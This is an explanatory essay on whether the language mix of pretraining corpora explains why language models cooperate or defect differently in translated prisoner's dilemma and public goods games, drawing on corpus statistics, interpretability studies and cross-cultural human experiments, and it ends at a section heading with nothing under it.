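# Does the language of pretraining text shape how language models cooperate and compete?

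## The claim and the games used to test it

Today's large language models learn to write by predicting text, most of it in English. Companies now use them as agents in negotiation tools and multi-agent assistants, where a model may have to choose between its own gain and a gain shared with others. To find out how models choose, researchers have borrowed the games economists and psychologists use to study cooperation among people. Some have translated the games and found that the same model can play differently in different languages.

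Why models play differently in different languages is an open question, but one possible explanation is their training text. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had several models play repeated games in more than one language. In one analysis, English had the highest rate of selfish play, which they thought probably reflected "game-theoretic and individualistic maximizing narratives" in a largely English training corpus. They suggested that Vietnamese prompts, by contrast, call up community-oriented norms associated with Vietnamese. They did not examine a corpus or train a model to test this explanation, and in other analyses in the paper, Vietnamese was among the languages with the most selfish play.

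### Three versions of the claim

Their explanation runs together several ideas that could be true or false separately.

In the whole-model version, a mostly English corpus gives a model individualistic norms, which it applies in every language it uses. In the prompt-language version, the model learns different norms from texts in different languages, and it follows the norms it learned from texts in the prompt language (the language in which a tester addresses the model). The subject-matter version attributes selfish choices to the many English textbooks, lecture notes and forum threads on game theory and economics, rather than to culture. In these texts, the standard answer to certain puzzles is to act selfishly, and a model that recognises the puzzle gives that answer.

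| Version | English-heavy model, playing in English | Same model, playing in Vietnamese | Chinese-heavy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model | Selfish | Just as selfish | More cooperative, whatever the language |
| Prompt-language | Selfish | More cooperative, if Vietnamese text is | Shifts with the prompt language, much as the English-heavy model does |
| Subject-matter | Selfish when the test looks like a textbook game | Also selfish, if the model recognises the game in Vietnamese | Selfish as far as its corpus holds the same literature, in Chinese or English |

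All three versions predict selfish play in English, so an experiment run only in English cannot distinguish them. Switching to Vietnamese separates the whole-model version from the prompt-language version. To test the subject-matter version, an experiment can keep the payoffs and the language the same but retell the game as a story about neighbours who share a well. If textbooks are the cause, selfish play should fall when the game no longer looks like a puzzle. Two of the versions could both be partly true.

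### Training stages and the share of English

Developers build a language model in two broad steps. In pretraining, by far the larger step, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge corpus of text. This produces a base model, which continues a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference optimisation (training on judgements of which of two answers is better) and reinforcement learning (scoring the model's own attempts and rewarding the good ones).

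Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but it trains the model's behavior directly. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean model that was pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned on a set of about 61 billion, less than one percent as many, before reinforcement learning. The models in the games of Huynh and colleagues, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had all been post-trained, so a selfish move by one of them could come from either pretraining or post-training. The two also overlap. In the second stage of A.X K2's pretraining, 22 percent of the mixture was instruction-style data in the format of fine-tuning examples.

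Language composition means the share of each human language in a pretraining corpus. Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that English accounts for 41.06 percent of the pages in one of the archive's 2026 crawls and Simplified Chinese for 4.99 percent. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts English speakers at 18.5 percent of the world's population and Chinese speakers at 14.3 percent.

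However, a crawl's mix of languages may differ from the web's. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of websites are in English. OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online, estimates shares of pages across the whole web, and its *www state of multilingualism* puts English at 20 percent and Chinese at 19 percent. If the OBDILCI estimate is roughly right, the crawls miss a lot of Chinese. Common Crawl itself says English is overrepresented, and in December 2024 it started a project to correct this.

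Developers then raise the English share further when they select and filter text. *MEXA* (2024) reports that it was over 92 percent for GPT-3 and 89.7 percent for Llama 2. Outsiders mostly have to guess the share for newer models. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates the mix of languages in each base model's pretraining data by having the model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and identifying the language of each. When tested on Llama 2, whose composition is public, the method gave rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model. This supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages, so the figures below are rough.

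| Corpus or model | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Japanese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7 | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63.4 | 0.1 | 36.4 |

The Qwen rows matter most for the claim. Qwen is a Chinese model family and an obvious candidate for the last column of the predictions, yet nearly three quarters of its text appears to be English. Comparing Qwen with Llama therefore means comparing a model trained on some Chinese with one trained on hardly any. Other national models also use little text in their national language. English makes up 72.7 percent of A.X K2's pretraining mixture in the first stage and 90.2 percent in the last, while Korean falls from 15.4 to 6.2 percent. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation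 Model for German and English* (2026) deliberately gave German extra weight, which brought it to 7.2 percent of the main phase. Chinese-centred models are so rare that *Chinese Tiny LLM* (2024), which presents one, called it uncertain whether any already existed.

Few developers publish the language composition of their pretraining data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open model releases and found that only two described it adequately. None of the 14 most open releases did, although anyone willing to do the work could count the languages in their data. Llama 2 met the requirement, but Llama 3.1 did not. So for most models in use, nobody outside the company has measured the language mix that supposedly shapes how they cooperate and compete.

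Vietnamese, the language in the contrast that Huynh and colleagues drew, makes up only 0.89 percent of the documents in FineWeb-2, a large web collection that excludes English, according to the table in *Apertus* (2025). Burkert and colleagues found that the quality of a model's translations closely follows the language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the share). This creates a confound, because a model that plays oddly in Vietnamese may have absorbed Vietnamese norms or may just have understood the rules less well.

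The norms a model learns from Chinese text depend heavily on how that text was cleaned. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sampled the Chinese part of Common Crawl and sorted its longer Chinese tokens by topic. In the 2026 sample, 68.72 percent of these tokens were adult content. In carefully cleaned Chinese corpora, spam, gambling and pornography together made up less than one percent. Raw web text is therefore a poor sample of how Chinese speakers think people should treat one another.

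### The games

Most of the tests use a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does so. The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player takes the action that benefits the group or partner.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest case, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player gets T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) if both cooperate, P (punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, for example with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0. With these payoffs, defecting earns 10 instead of 6 if the partner cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Each player does better by defecting whatever the partner does, but two defectors get only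 2 each, while two cooperators would get 6 each. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other (here 12 against 10).

Some experiments state the payoffs as penalties, like the prison sentences in the original story, so the smallest number is best. This is easy to get wrong. Huynh and colleagues print the order T (10) > R (6) > P (2) > S (0), which fits gains, but they treat the numbers as penalties, and they define defection as the option that gives each player a penalty of 6 if both choose it. Read as penalties, their table is still a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 0, R = 2, P = 6 and S = 10. But a selfish player who mistook the penalties for gains would choose the option that the analysis counts as cooperation.

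The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of N players either pays a stake into a common pool or keeps it. The organiser multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides it equally among all N, whoever paid. A player's result for the round is

$$\text{payoff} = \frac{r \times \text{total paid in}}{N} - \text{own payment}$$

Suppose there are three players, a stake of 10 and a multiplier of 2. If only one player contributes, the pool of 10 becomes 20 and each player receives 6.67, so the contributor loses 3.33 and the other two gain 6.67 each. If all three contribute, the pool of 30 becomes 60 and each player receives 20, for a gain of 10. If one of the three holds back, the pool of 20 becomes 40 and each player receives 13.33, so the free-rider gains 13.33 and each contributor gains 3.33. Contributing costs a player 3.33 and adds 10 to the group's total, whatever the others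 do.

The dilemma exists as long as the multiplier, r, lies between 1 and the number of players, N. A higher multiplier reduces the contributor's loss and increases the group's gain, so a cooperation rate means little unless the multiplier is reported with it. Huynh and colleagues used multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9 with three players. At 1.1, a contributor gives up 6.33 to raise the group's total by 1, while at 2.9 a contributor gives up 0.33 to raise it by 19.

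Two other games involve dividing a sum of money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give another, who has no say. Since the recipient can't reject the split, any gift looks like generosity or a sense of fairness. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. A large offer may then come from fairness or from fear of rejection, so researchers often compare the two games. Rejections are also informative, because a player who turns down 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to punish an offer that seemed unfair.

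In a shared-resource game, players draw on a stock that grows back. For example, a lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to a limit of 100. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain and the stock recovers to 50. The same catch the next month would require 75 tonnes, so the fishers empty the lake. The harm from selfish play is delayed, and players have to work out the safe catch before they can keep to it, so a collapse can result from either greed or miscalculation.

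### Strategies in repeated play

When players meet many times, the pattern of their moves can be more informative than the cooperation rate. Four simple rules recur in the literature. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore what the partner does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's previous move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats the player's own last move after a payoff of T or R and switches after P or S.

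The rules differ most after a mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The partner retaliates in the next round, just as the first player returns to cooperation, and the two keep punishing each other in turn. If both players use win-stay-lose-shift, the one who defected by accident earns T and defects again, while the other earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P and switch back to cooperation. But a win-stay-lose-shift player who accidentally defects against a partner who always cooperates earns T and keeps defecting.

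When neither player defects, though, the rules can be impossible to tell apart. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well. Huynh and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial sequences of play to infer which rule a model was following, and had to add hand-written checks for sequences that match more than one rule. Labels such as "tit-for-tat player" are therefore inferences, and less certain than a count of cooperative moves.

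If both players know which round is the last, a purely self-interested player defects in that round, because cooperating can't earn any cooperation later. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn any either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Textbooks call this backward induction. The subject-matter version therefore predicts defection throughout short games with an announced end. This prediction is not firm, though, because the same textbooks also explain why tit-for-tat does well in long games and report that people often cooperate where, in theory, they should defect.

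### From individualism to defection

In cultural psychology, individualism and collectivism are the ends of a scale that runs from putting personal goals and autonomy first to putting the group and its harmony first. Huynh and colleagues give too little argument for the step from individualistic text to selfish play.

Even solid proof that English text is more individualistic would not show that English prompts should produce more defection. Someone who puts personal goals first may still keep promises, contribute a fair share and expect strangers to do the same, and plenty of individualistic writing praises honest dealing between people who owe each other only what they agreed to. Even plain self-interest often favors cooperation when the game continues and the partner can retaliate. Collectivist norms often concern loyalty to one's own family, firm or community, and the anonymous partner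 in a prisoner's dilemma belongs to none of these. A collectivist player could therefore be generous to insiders and hard on everyone else without breaking those norms. Huynh and colleagues describe play in English as competitive, which differs from individualistic because a competitive player wants to finish ahead of the partner and may give up points to do it.

Questionnaires and games also measure different things. A questionnaire might include a question about whether people should put the group before themselves, while a game records the move a model makes when points are at stake. A model's stated values could easily differ from its moves, because writing about how people should behave is a different body of text from accounts of what they did when money was involved, and because post-training gives an assistant a lot of practice at talking about values. A model's support for group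 harmony in a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how it will play a public goods game.

A model's moves may also reflect its instructions rather than its norms. The public goods prompt used by Huynh and colleagues tells each player, "Your goal is to maximize your personal payoff." A model that keeps its stake after reading this may have selfish norms or may just be following the instruction. If the same model contributes more often in one language than in another, its norms may differ between the languages, or it may follow instructions more closely in one of them.

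## How training text could attach norms to a language

A language model can learn norms through next-token prediction because what comes next in a text often depends on who is writing it. This can happen even though the training objective doesn't explicitly teach the model how to play a public goods game.

A forum post might begin, "My neighbour asked me to help pay for the new fence, and I". A writer who thinks neighbours should split such costs will probably continue differently from one who thinks the fence is the neighbour's problem. To predict the next words well, a model has to use the opening, including its language, as evidence about the writer. If writers of Vietnamese posts like this one more often pay their half, the model learns to make that ending more probable after a Vietnamese opening, and it can do so without any idea of Vietnamese culture. When a researcher later gives the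 model a game in Vietnamese, the model continues that text in the same way, and the continuation is its move.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used an invented encyclopedia to show that a language model can infer an author's type from text and that this inference controls what the model writes. One third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, one third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles without labeling who wrote which. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that type's statements 89 percent of the time. Andreas cautions that models trained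 on real text do this less cleanly.

Models respond differently to a language than to a stated nationality, though. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, put 600 questions about everyday conflicts to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models either received and answered a question in a language such as Korean, or answered it in English "as a native Korean speaker". Across twelve languages, the advice differed between the two conditions. When the models had to pick a type of action, the English-speaking personas chose confrontation more often and softer options, such as mediation or compromise, less often. One plausible reason is that Korean text and English text about Koreans are written by different people. If so, telling a model in English to play a game "as a Vietnamese person" is a poor substitute for translating the game into Vietnamese.

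### Languages as mixtures of authors

A simple formula describes how the language of a prompt could change a model's moves:

$$p(\text{action} \mid \text{language}) = \sum_k p(k \mid \text{language}) \times p(\text{action} \mid k)$$

Each k is a norm pattern, a way of behaving that many authors share. The first term is the weight the model gives that pattern after seeing the language, and the second is how often an author with that pattern takes the action.

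Suppose there are only two patterns, a selfish one that cooperates 30 percent of the time and a generous one that cooperates 70 percent of the time. English gives the selfish pattern a weight of 0.6, so the cooperation rate in English is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46 percent. Vietnamese gives it a weight of 0.3, which makes 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 58 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

A model that has read little Vietnamese may not have learned a separate mixture for it, and may instead use what it learned from English. If three quarters of its Vietnamese mixture comes from English, the selfish pattern's weight in Vietnamese becomes 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525, and the gap between the two languages shrinks from 0.3 to 0.075.

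| Prompt language | Weight of selfish pattern | Weight of generous pattern | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 0.4 | 46% |
| Vietnamese, with its own mixture | 0.3 | 0.7 | 58% |
| Vietnamese, three quarters borrowed from English | 0.525 | 0.475 | 49% |

The gap falls from 12 points to 3 because only the unborrowed quarter of the mixture still differs. The formula gives the prompt-language version of the claim when nothing is borrowed, and the whole-model version, in which the model plays the same way in every language, when everything is. Real models probably lie somewhere between, and a small gap takes many more decisions to detect. An experimenter needs about 270 independent decisions in each language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 12-point gap at the usual significance threshold, and about 4,300 for a 3-point gap.

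The subject-matter version needs a third pattern, the textbook author, who cooperates perhaps 10 percent of the time. Suppose that seeing a payoff table leads the model to give this pattern a weight of 0.8 in English but only 0.5 in Vietnamese, where there are fewer game theory texts. Suppose the remaining weight goes to everyday norms, which produce 46 percent cooperation in both languages. The model then cooperates 17 percent of the time in English and 28 percent in Vietnamese. This 11-point gap is nearly as large as the first one, even though the example assumes no cultural difference.

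### Do the languages share their concepts?

How much a model uses what it learned from text in one language when it works in another depends partly on how it stores what it has learned. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the model converts the last one into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this final conversion to a hidden state from a middle layer, to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

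In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to estimate word probabilities at each layer of Llama 2, whose mostly English corpus was only 0.13 percent Chinese. They gave it tasks with one obvious answer, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English "flower" had a noticeable probability. The English word rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. They proposed that the middle layers work with abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and then from English into Chinese.

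Later work extended this to whole sentences. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write sentences in several languages and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it did for 71 percent of words in Gemma 2, 69 percent in Mixtral, 55 percent in Llama 3.1 and 41 percent in Aya 23, which its developers trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to their hidden states. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. This result is harder to dismiss than the percentages because the vectors changed what the models wrote.

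The percentages depend on the tool. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three tools to the same hidden states. The plain logit lens gave English a large share. A "tuned" lens, which corrects each layer before decoding it, gave more weight to the languages of the task. So did a method that ignores words and compares each hidden state with clusters of states from texts in known languages. Bayazit and colleagues could not say which tool is right because the true answer is unknown. The tuned lens is also biased, because it is trained to match the model's final state, which could hide the use of English in earlier layers. Even so, "the model thinks in English" is too strong a reading of the logit lens. English was also less prominent in Aya 23 and Apertus than in Llama 2, which fits the order that Schut and colleagues found.

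Experiments that overwrite hidden states give firmer evidence. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took the hidden state from a prompt that a 34-layer Gemma 3 base model handled well and copied it into a prompt the model handled badly, one layer at a time. When the copied state came from a translation into English, the output switched to English from about layers 15 and 16. At those layers, a state from a random sentence worked as well as one from the same sentence, so the state carried only an instruction to write English. Content transferred one layer later, as shown on reading-comprehension questions. When the state came from the same question in another language, accuracy rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17, but it stayed near chance when the state came from a different question. The output switched to a specific language other than English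 only from around layer 24. Two other base models showed the same order.

This weakens the argument that a model's lean towards English leads it to adopt English norms. If the model represents the output language separately from the content, the English words detected with the logit lens may partly reflect a default output language. The whole-model version of the argument requires the content to be English too.

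Language models do seem to share concepts across languages. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) introduced a way to move a concept between languages, and in *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) applied it to 26 stages in the pretraining of EuroLLM, a small European model. They averaged the model's hidden states for "mill" over translations between several languages, then inserted the average while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French. If the languages share the concept, the model should write the French for "mill". Substitutions like this worked from early in pretraining. For Chinese and Russian output, averages that included no English worked as well as states taken from English, or better, which counts against the idea that the shared concept space is specifically English.

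Models can develop features shared across languages without training on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with English making up from 20 to 90 percent of the text, and one more with no English. In all the 12-layer models, the middle layers relied on features active across languages, while the first and last layers were more language-specific. Sharing therefore looks like a general property of these networks. It would spread the norms of whichever language supplies most of the text, as the whole-model version also predicts for a truly Chinese-heavy model.

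Adding text in another language can also change how a model represents English concepts. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 otherwise similar small models on either English alone or English plus one of eight other languages. They measured the positions of 1,000 English concepts on 50 contrasts, including individualism versus collectivism. In all 32 comparisons, these positions differed more between bilingual and English-only models than between English-only models with different random starts. This counts somewhat against a strict prompt-language version, in which each language would keep its own norms. But the concepts moved in different directions depending on the added language, each bilingual condition had only one training run, and the study measured positions inside the models, not what the models wrote.

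Some models visibly pivot through English. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examines agents that use a tool to translate a task into English, plan in English and then answer. Removing the tool made the agents' behavior less consistent across languages, especially in the models that had used it heavily. Two models still pivoted in over 99 percent of cases when told not to. An agent that does this with a Vietnamese game is in effect playing in English, so its results will look like the whole-model version regardless of what it learned from Vietnamese text.

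By contrast, *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. Its explanation is that models do better in English when the relevant knowledge is better documented in English. If knowledge can stay tied to the language it was recorded in, norms might too, which the prompt-language version requires.

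Most of this evidence concerns words and facts, and sharing those across languages does not determine the weights in the mixture formula. A model could represent "keep the stake" identically in English and Vietnamese and still assign it a higher probability in English, because its hidden states also carry information about the language. Shared concepts do make patterns learned from English likely to be available in Vietnamese. Those patterns include the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma, so this evidence supports the subject-matter version at least as much as the whole-model version.

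### Translated text

Text in a language may not come from its speakers. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, matched sentences with their translations across 90 languages, using 6.4 billion sentences from web crawls made between 2017 and 2020. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations were, which suggests machine translation. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the least data appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data.

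The subject matter also changes, with conversation and opinion making up 22.5 percent of the sentences that existed in two languages and 40.1 percent of those in eight or more. When Thompson and colleagues traced a sample of such sentences, most led to low-effort English articles on topics like being taken more seriously at work or deciding to be happy. Translating this kind of text in bulk is especially likely to carry norms from one language into another, because advice on how to live and deal with colleagues is full of norms.

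Some developers deliberately add translations. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a pretraining corpus in ten languages built by translating selected English web pages. In the formula, all such text raises the share that a language borrows from English. A model could therefore follow the prompt-language version exactly, giving each language the norms of its text, and still play almost the same way in every language.

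Translation leaves traces in text, however. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models on English text that had been machine-translated from 24 languages. All of them predicted ordinary English text worse than a model trained on native English. Models whose source languages were grammatically similar predicted each other's training text better, so the source language was still detectable after translation. Kunz tested grammar and prediction, not norms, and used text translated only into English. But if a model can distinguish translated Vietnamese from native Vietnamese, it could attach different norms to each. Researchers often write games in English and then translate them, so a Vietnamese prompt may resemble translated web pages more than text by Vietnamese authors.

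### Weak skill

A model may also play differently in a language because it understands the game less well in that language. Körner and colleagues found that EuroLLM mostly failed to translate single words into or out of Swahili and Welsh, two languages missing from its training corpus. Harrasse and colleagues traced part of the problem to tokenization. Even a tokenizer balanced across their five languages often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the model's first layers had to reassemble before processing their meaning.

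Misreading the rules can look just like a cultural difference. Suppose a model cooperates 10 percent of the time in English and has the same norms in Vietnamese, but misreads the Vietnamese rules in 30 percent of games and then picks at random. Its cooperation rate in Vietnamese is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 percent. Different norms produced the same 12-point rise in the first example.

A second game, with payoffs that favour cooperation more, can separate the two explanations. If the model cooperates 90 percent of the time in English, the same confusion would lower the Vietnamese rate to 78 percent, because random errors pull every rate towards one half. More generous norms should not lower it. Errors may also follow a pattern, since a confused model might always take the option listed first. Experimenters can check for that by swapping the order of the options. They can also ask the model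 to work out a few payoffs in each language before it plays.

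## What human experiments lead us to expect

Huynh and colleagues' explanation for selfish play in English depends on the assumption that people who write in English cooperate less than others, or at least write as if they do. Economists and psychologists have measured cooperation in many countries, but their results give this assumption little support.

### Cooperation across societies

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports results from the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. The stake was worth a day or two's wages. Mean offers ranged from 26 percent of the stake among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamelara, whale hunters in Indonesia. In industrial societies, mean offers are typically close to 44 percent, higher than in most of these groups. How much people in a group gain by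 working together and how much they rely on markets jointly explained 68 percent of the variance in mean offers. Both were associated with higher offers, which is evidence against the idea that a commercial culture produces selfish players.

Henrich and colleagues think the players looked for a familiar situation that resembled the game. The Orma of Kenya called the public goods game *harambee*, their word for village collections that pay for schools and roads, and contributed 58 percent of their stake. The Machiguenga, who rarely cooperate outside the family, contributed 22 percent. A language model may similarly match a game to situations in its training text, but the closest match for a payoff table could be a textbook exercise.

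People in these societies wrote hardly any of the text that models learn from. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, who are more like the people who wrote that text. Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds, with 20 tokens per player in each round. Every token contributed gave each member 0.4 tokens (a multiplier of 1.6). In a second condition, players could also spend one token to deduct three from another member. The table gives mean contributions out of 20 for some of the cities, with simple averages for the two groups of cities.

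| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Average of these three | 7.0 | 15.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Average of all 13 other cities | 8.9 | 12.2 |

Without punishment, the three English-speaking cities contributed about 2 tokens less than the others, and Melbourne came last of the 16 cities. With punishment, they contributed 3.5 tokens more, and Boston came first. The game without punishment best supports the assumption and is also closer to the public goods game that Huynh and colleagues gave to models. But three cities are a very small sample, and even without punishment Boston contributed slightly more than the average of the other 13.

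The order changed because in some cities players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Players contributed less in cities where this kind of punishment was more severe (a rank correlation of −0.90). It was also more severe in collectivist societies. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people there may be more inclined to see anonymous strangers as outsiders.

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own nation, from another nation or of unknown nationality. People cooperated more with their compatriots, to a similar degree in all 42 nations.

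The two largest bodies of evidence conflict on whether cooperation differs much between societies. *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022) combined 1,506 studies of social dilemmas from 70 societies. After adjusting for ten features of the studies, it found very little variation between societies. Sorting the societies into cultural groups explained none of that variation, and linguistic distance explained little. None of the factors tested, including collectivism, predicted cooperation. A separate analysis of 514 studies across 41 US states had the same result.

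Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, instead gave one game to representative samples in 125 countries, a total of 50,339 people. In the US version, each player chose between $100 and $70, and if both players in a pair took the $70, a climate charity received $400. Worldwide, 69 percent cooperated by taking the smaller amount, from 28 percent in Egypt to 91–92 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. The rate was 86 percent in Australia and New Zealand, 81 percent in North America, and 66 percent in South and East Asia. Countries one standard deviation higher in individualism had cooperation rates about 8 percentage points higher.

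Andre and colleagues fairly point out that most of the studies in the meta-analysis used Western samples and students, and that their designs varied so widely that adjusting for them may have hidden real differences. But cooperating in their own game benefits the climate rather than the partner, so the game partly measures concern about global warming. Individualistic countries also tend to be richer and have stronger courts, and both were associated with higher cooperation, so the 8 points cannot be credited to individualism alone. Still, neither study found that individualistic societies cooperate less.

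### The same game in two languages

Countries differ in much more than language. Giving bilingual people the same game in one language or the other is more like switching a model's prompt language than comparing countries is.

The result most often cited in support of the claim comes from *Cultural Accommodation and Language Priming* (Akkermans, Harzing and van Witteloostuijn, 2010), in which 358 Dutch students played a prisoner's dilemma. When the game was in English, earlier exposure to an English-speaking culture was associated with less cooperation. Akkermans and colleagues argue that living abroad leaves people with habits that the language later reactivates. Such an effect would apply only to people with that experience, not to everyone who reads English. The students were also not randomly assigned to live abroad, so those who had may have differed from the rest in other ways.

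*Cooperating or competing in three languages* (Gargalianou, Urbig and van Witteloostuijn, 2017) later tested the cultural explanation more directly by adding a second foreign language. In the experiment, 422 Flemish participants set prices against a competitor in Dutch, English or French. If languages carry the norms of their cultures, people should cooperate less in English than in French, which belongs to a more cooperative cultural cluster that includes Belgium. Participants played differently in their native language than in the foreign ones, in a way that depended on gender, but their play did not differ between English and French. The effect therefore seems to come from using a foreign language rather than from the norms of its culture. One possible reason is comprehension, since people who understand a game less well sometimes cooperate more. Weak skill in a language creates the same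 confound for models.

Evidence from Chinese and English supports the claim somewhat better. In *Thinking in Chinese vs. Thinking in English*, Li (2010) gave bilingual people instructions in one of the two languages. In a trust game, one player sends money, the amount increases before it arrives, and the other player decides how much to return. People were more trusting and more trustworthy when the instructions were in Chinese. The language made no difference in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no decision. A plausible interpretation is that the language changed what players expected of each other but not how generous they were.

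Cultural cues can affect cooperation even when the language stays the same. In *Dynamic Influences of Culture on Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chinese-American participants looked at either Chinese or American cultural icons before playing, and those who saw the Chinese icons cooperated more with friends. Language models are usually tested with anonymous partners, so this result is weak evidence about how they will play. In *Competitive and opportunistic behavior in a prisoner's dilemma game*, Boone and van Witteloostuijn (1999) used Dutch undergraduates to replicate an earlier comparison between ethnic groups in the United States, and they also report that culture matters.

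### Economics students

The subject-matter version is that text about economics and game theory makes models less cooperative, and here the human differences are larger. Marwell and Ames's *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981) found that economics graduate students put about 20 percent of their money into a public good, while other participants put in about 49 percent. Frank, Gilovich and Regan's *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993) reported that economics majors defected in 60 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and other students in 39 percent. That gap almost disappeared when players could promise each other to cooperate.

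Researchers disagree about whether economics courses make students selfish or selfish students choose economics. Frank and colleagues favored the first explanation, partly because other students cooperated more as they approached graduation, while economics majors showed no such trend. Carter and Irons (1991), in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, had already found evidence for self-selection. Economics students kept more for themselves in an ultimatum game, but the difference was already present among first-year students. Frey and Meier (2003) found the same pattern in donations at the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to pay into funds for fellow students in need. Economics and business students gave less from the start, and the gap did not widen with further study.

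Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) questioned whether the games predict behavior outside the lab. They left envelopes containing $10 in classrooms, and economics students returned more of them than other students. Self-selection seems to explain much of the gap between economics students and others in the games, though training could also have a smaller effect.

This dispute matters less for a language model than for a university, because a model trained on economics texts could pick up the selfish answer whichever side is right. If selfish people choose economics, they write more of the texts, and if the courses make people selfish, the texts contain the arguments that persuade them.

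The wording of a game can affect cooperation as much as who is playing. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross gave people the same prisoner's dilemma under two names, with the same payoffs and in the same language. About two thirds cooperated at first when it was called the "Community Game", compared with about one third when it was called the "Wall Street Game".

### What a faithful copy would do

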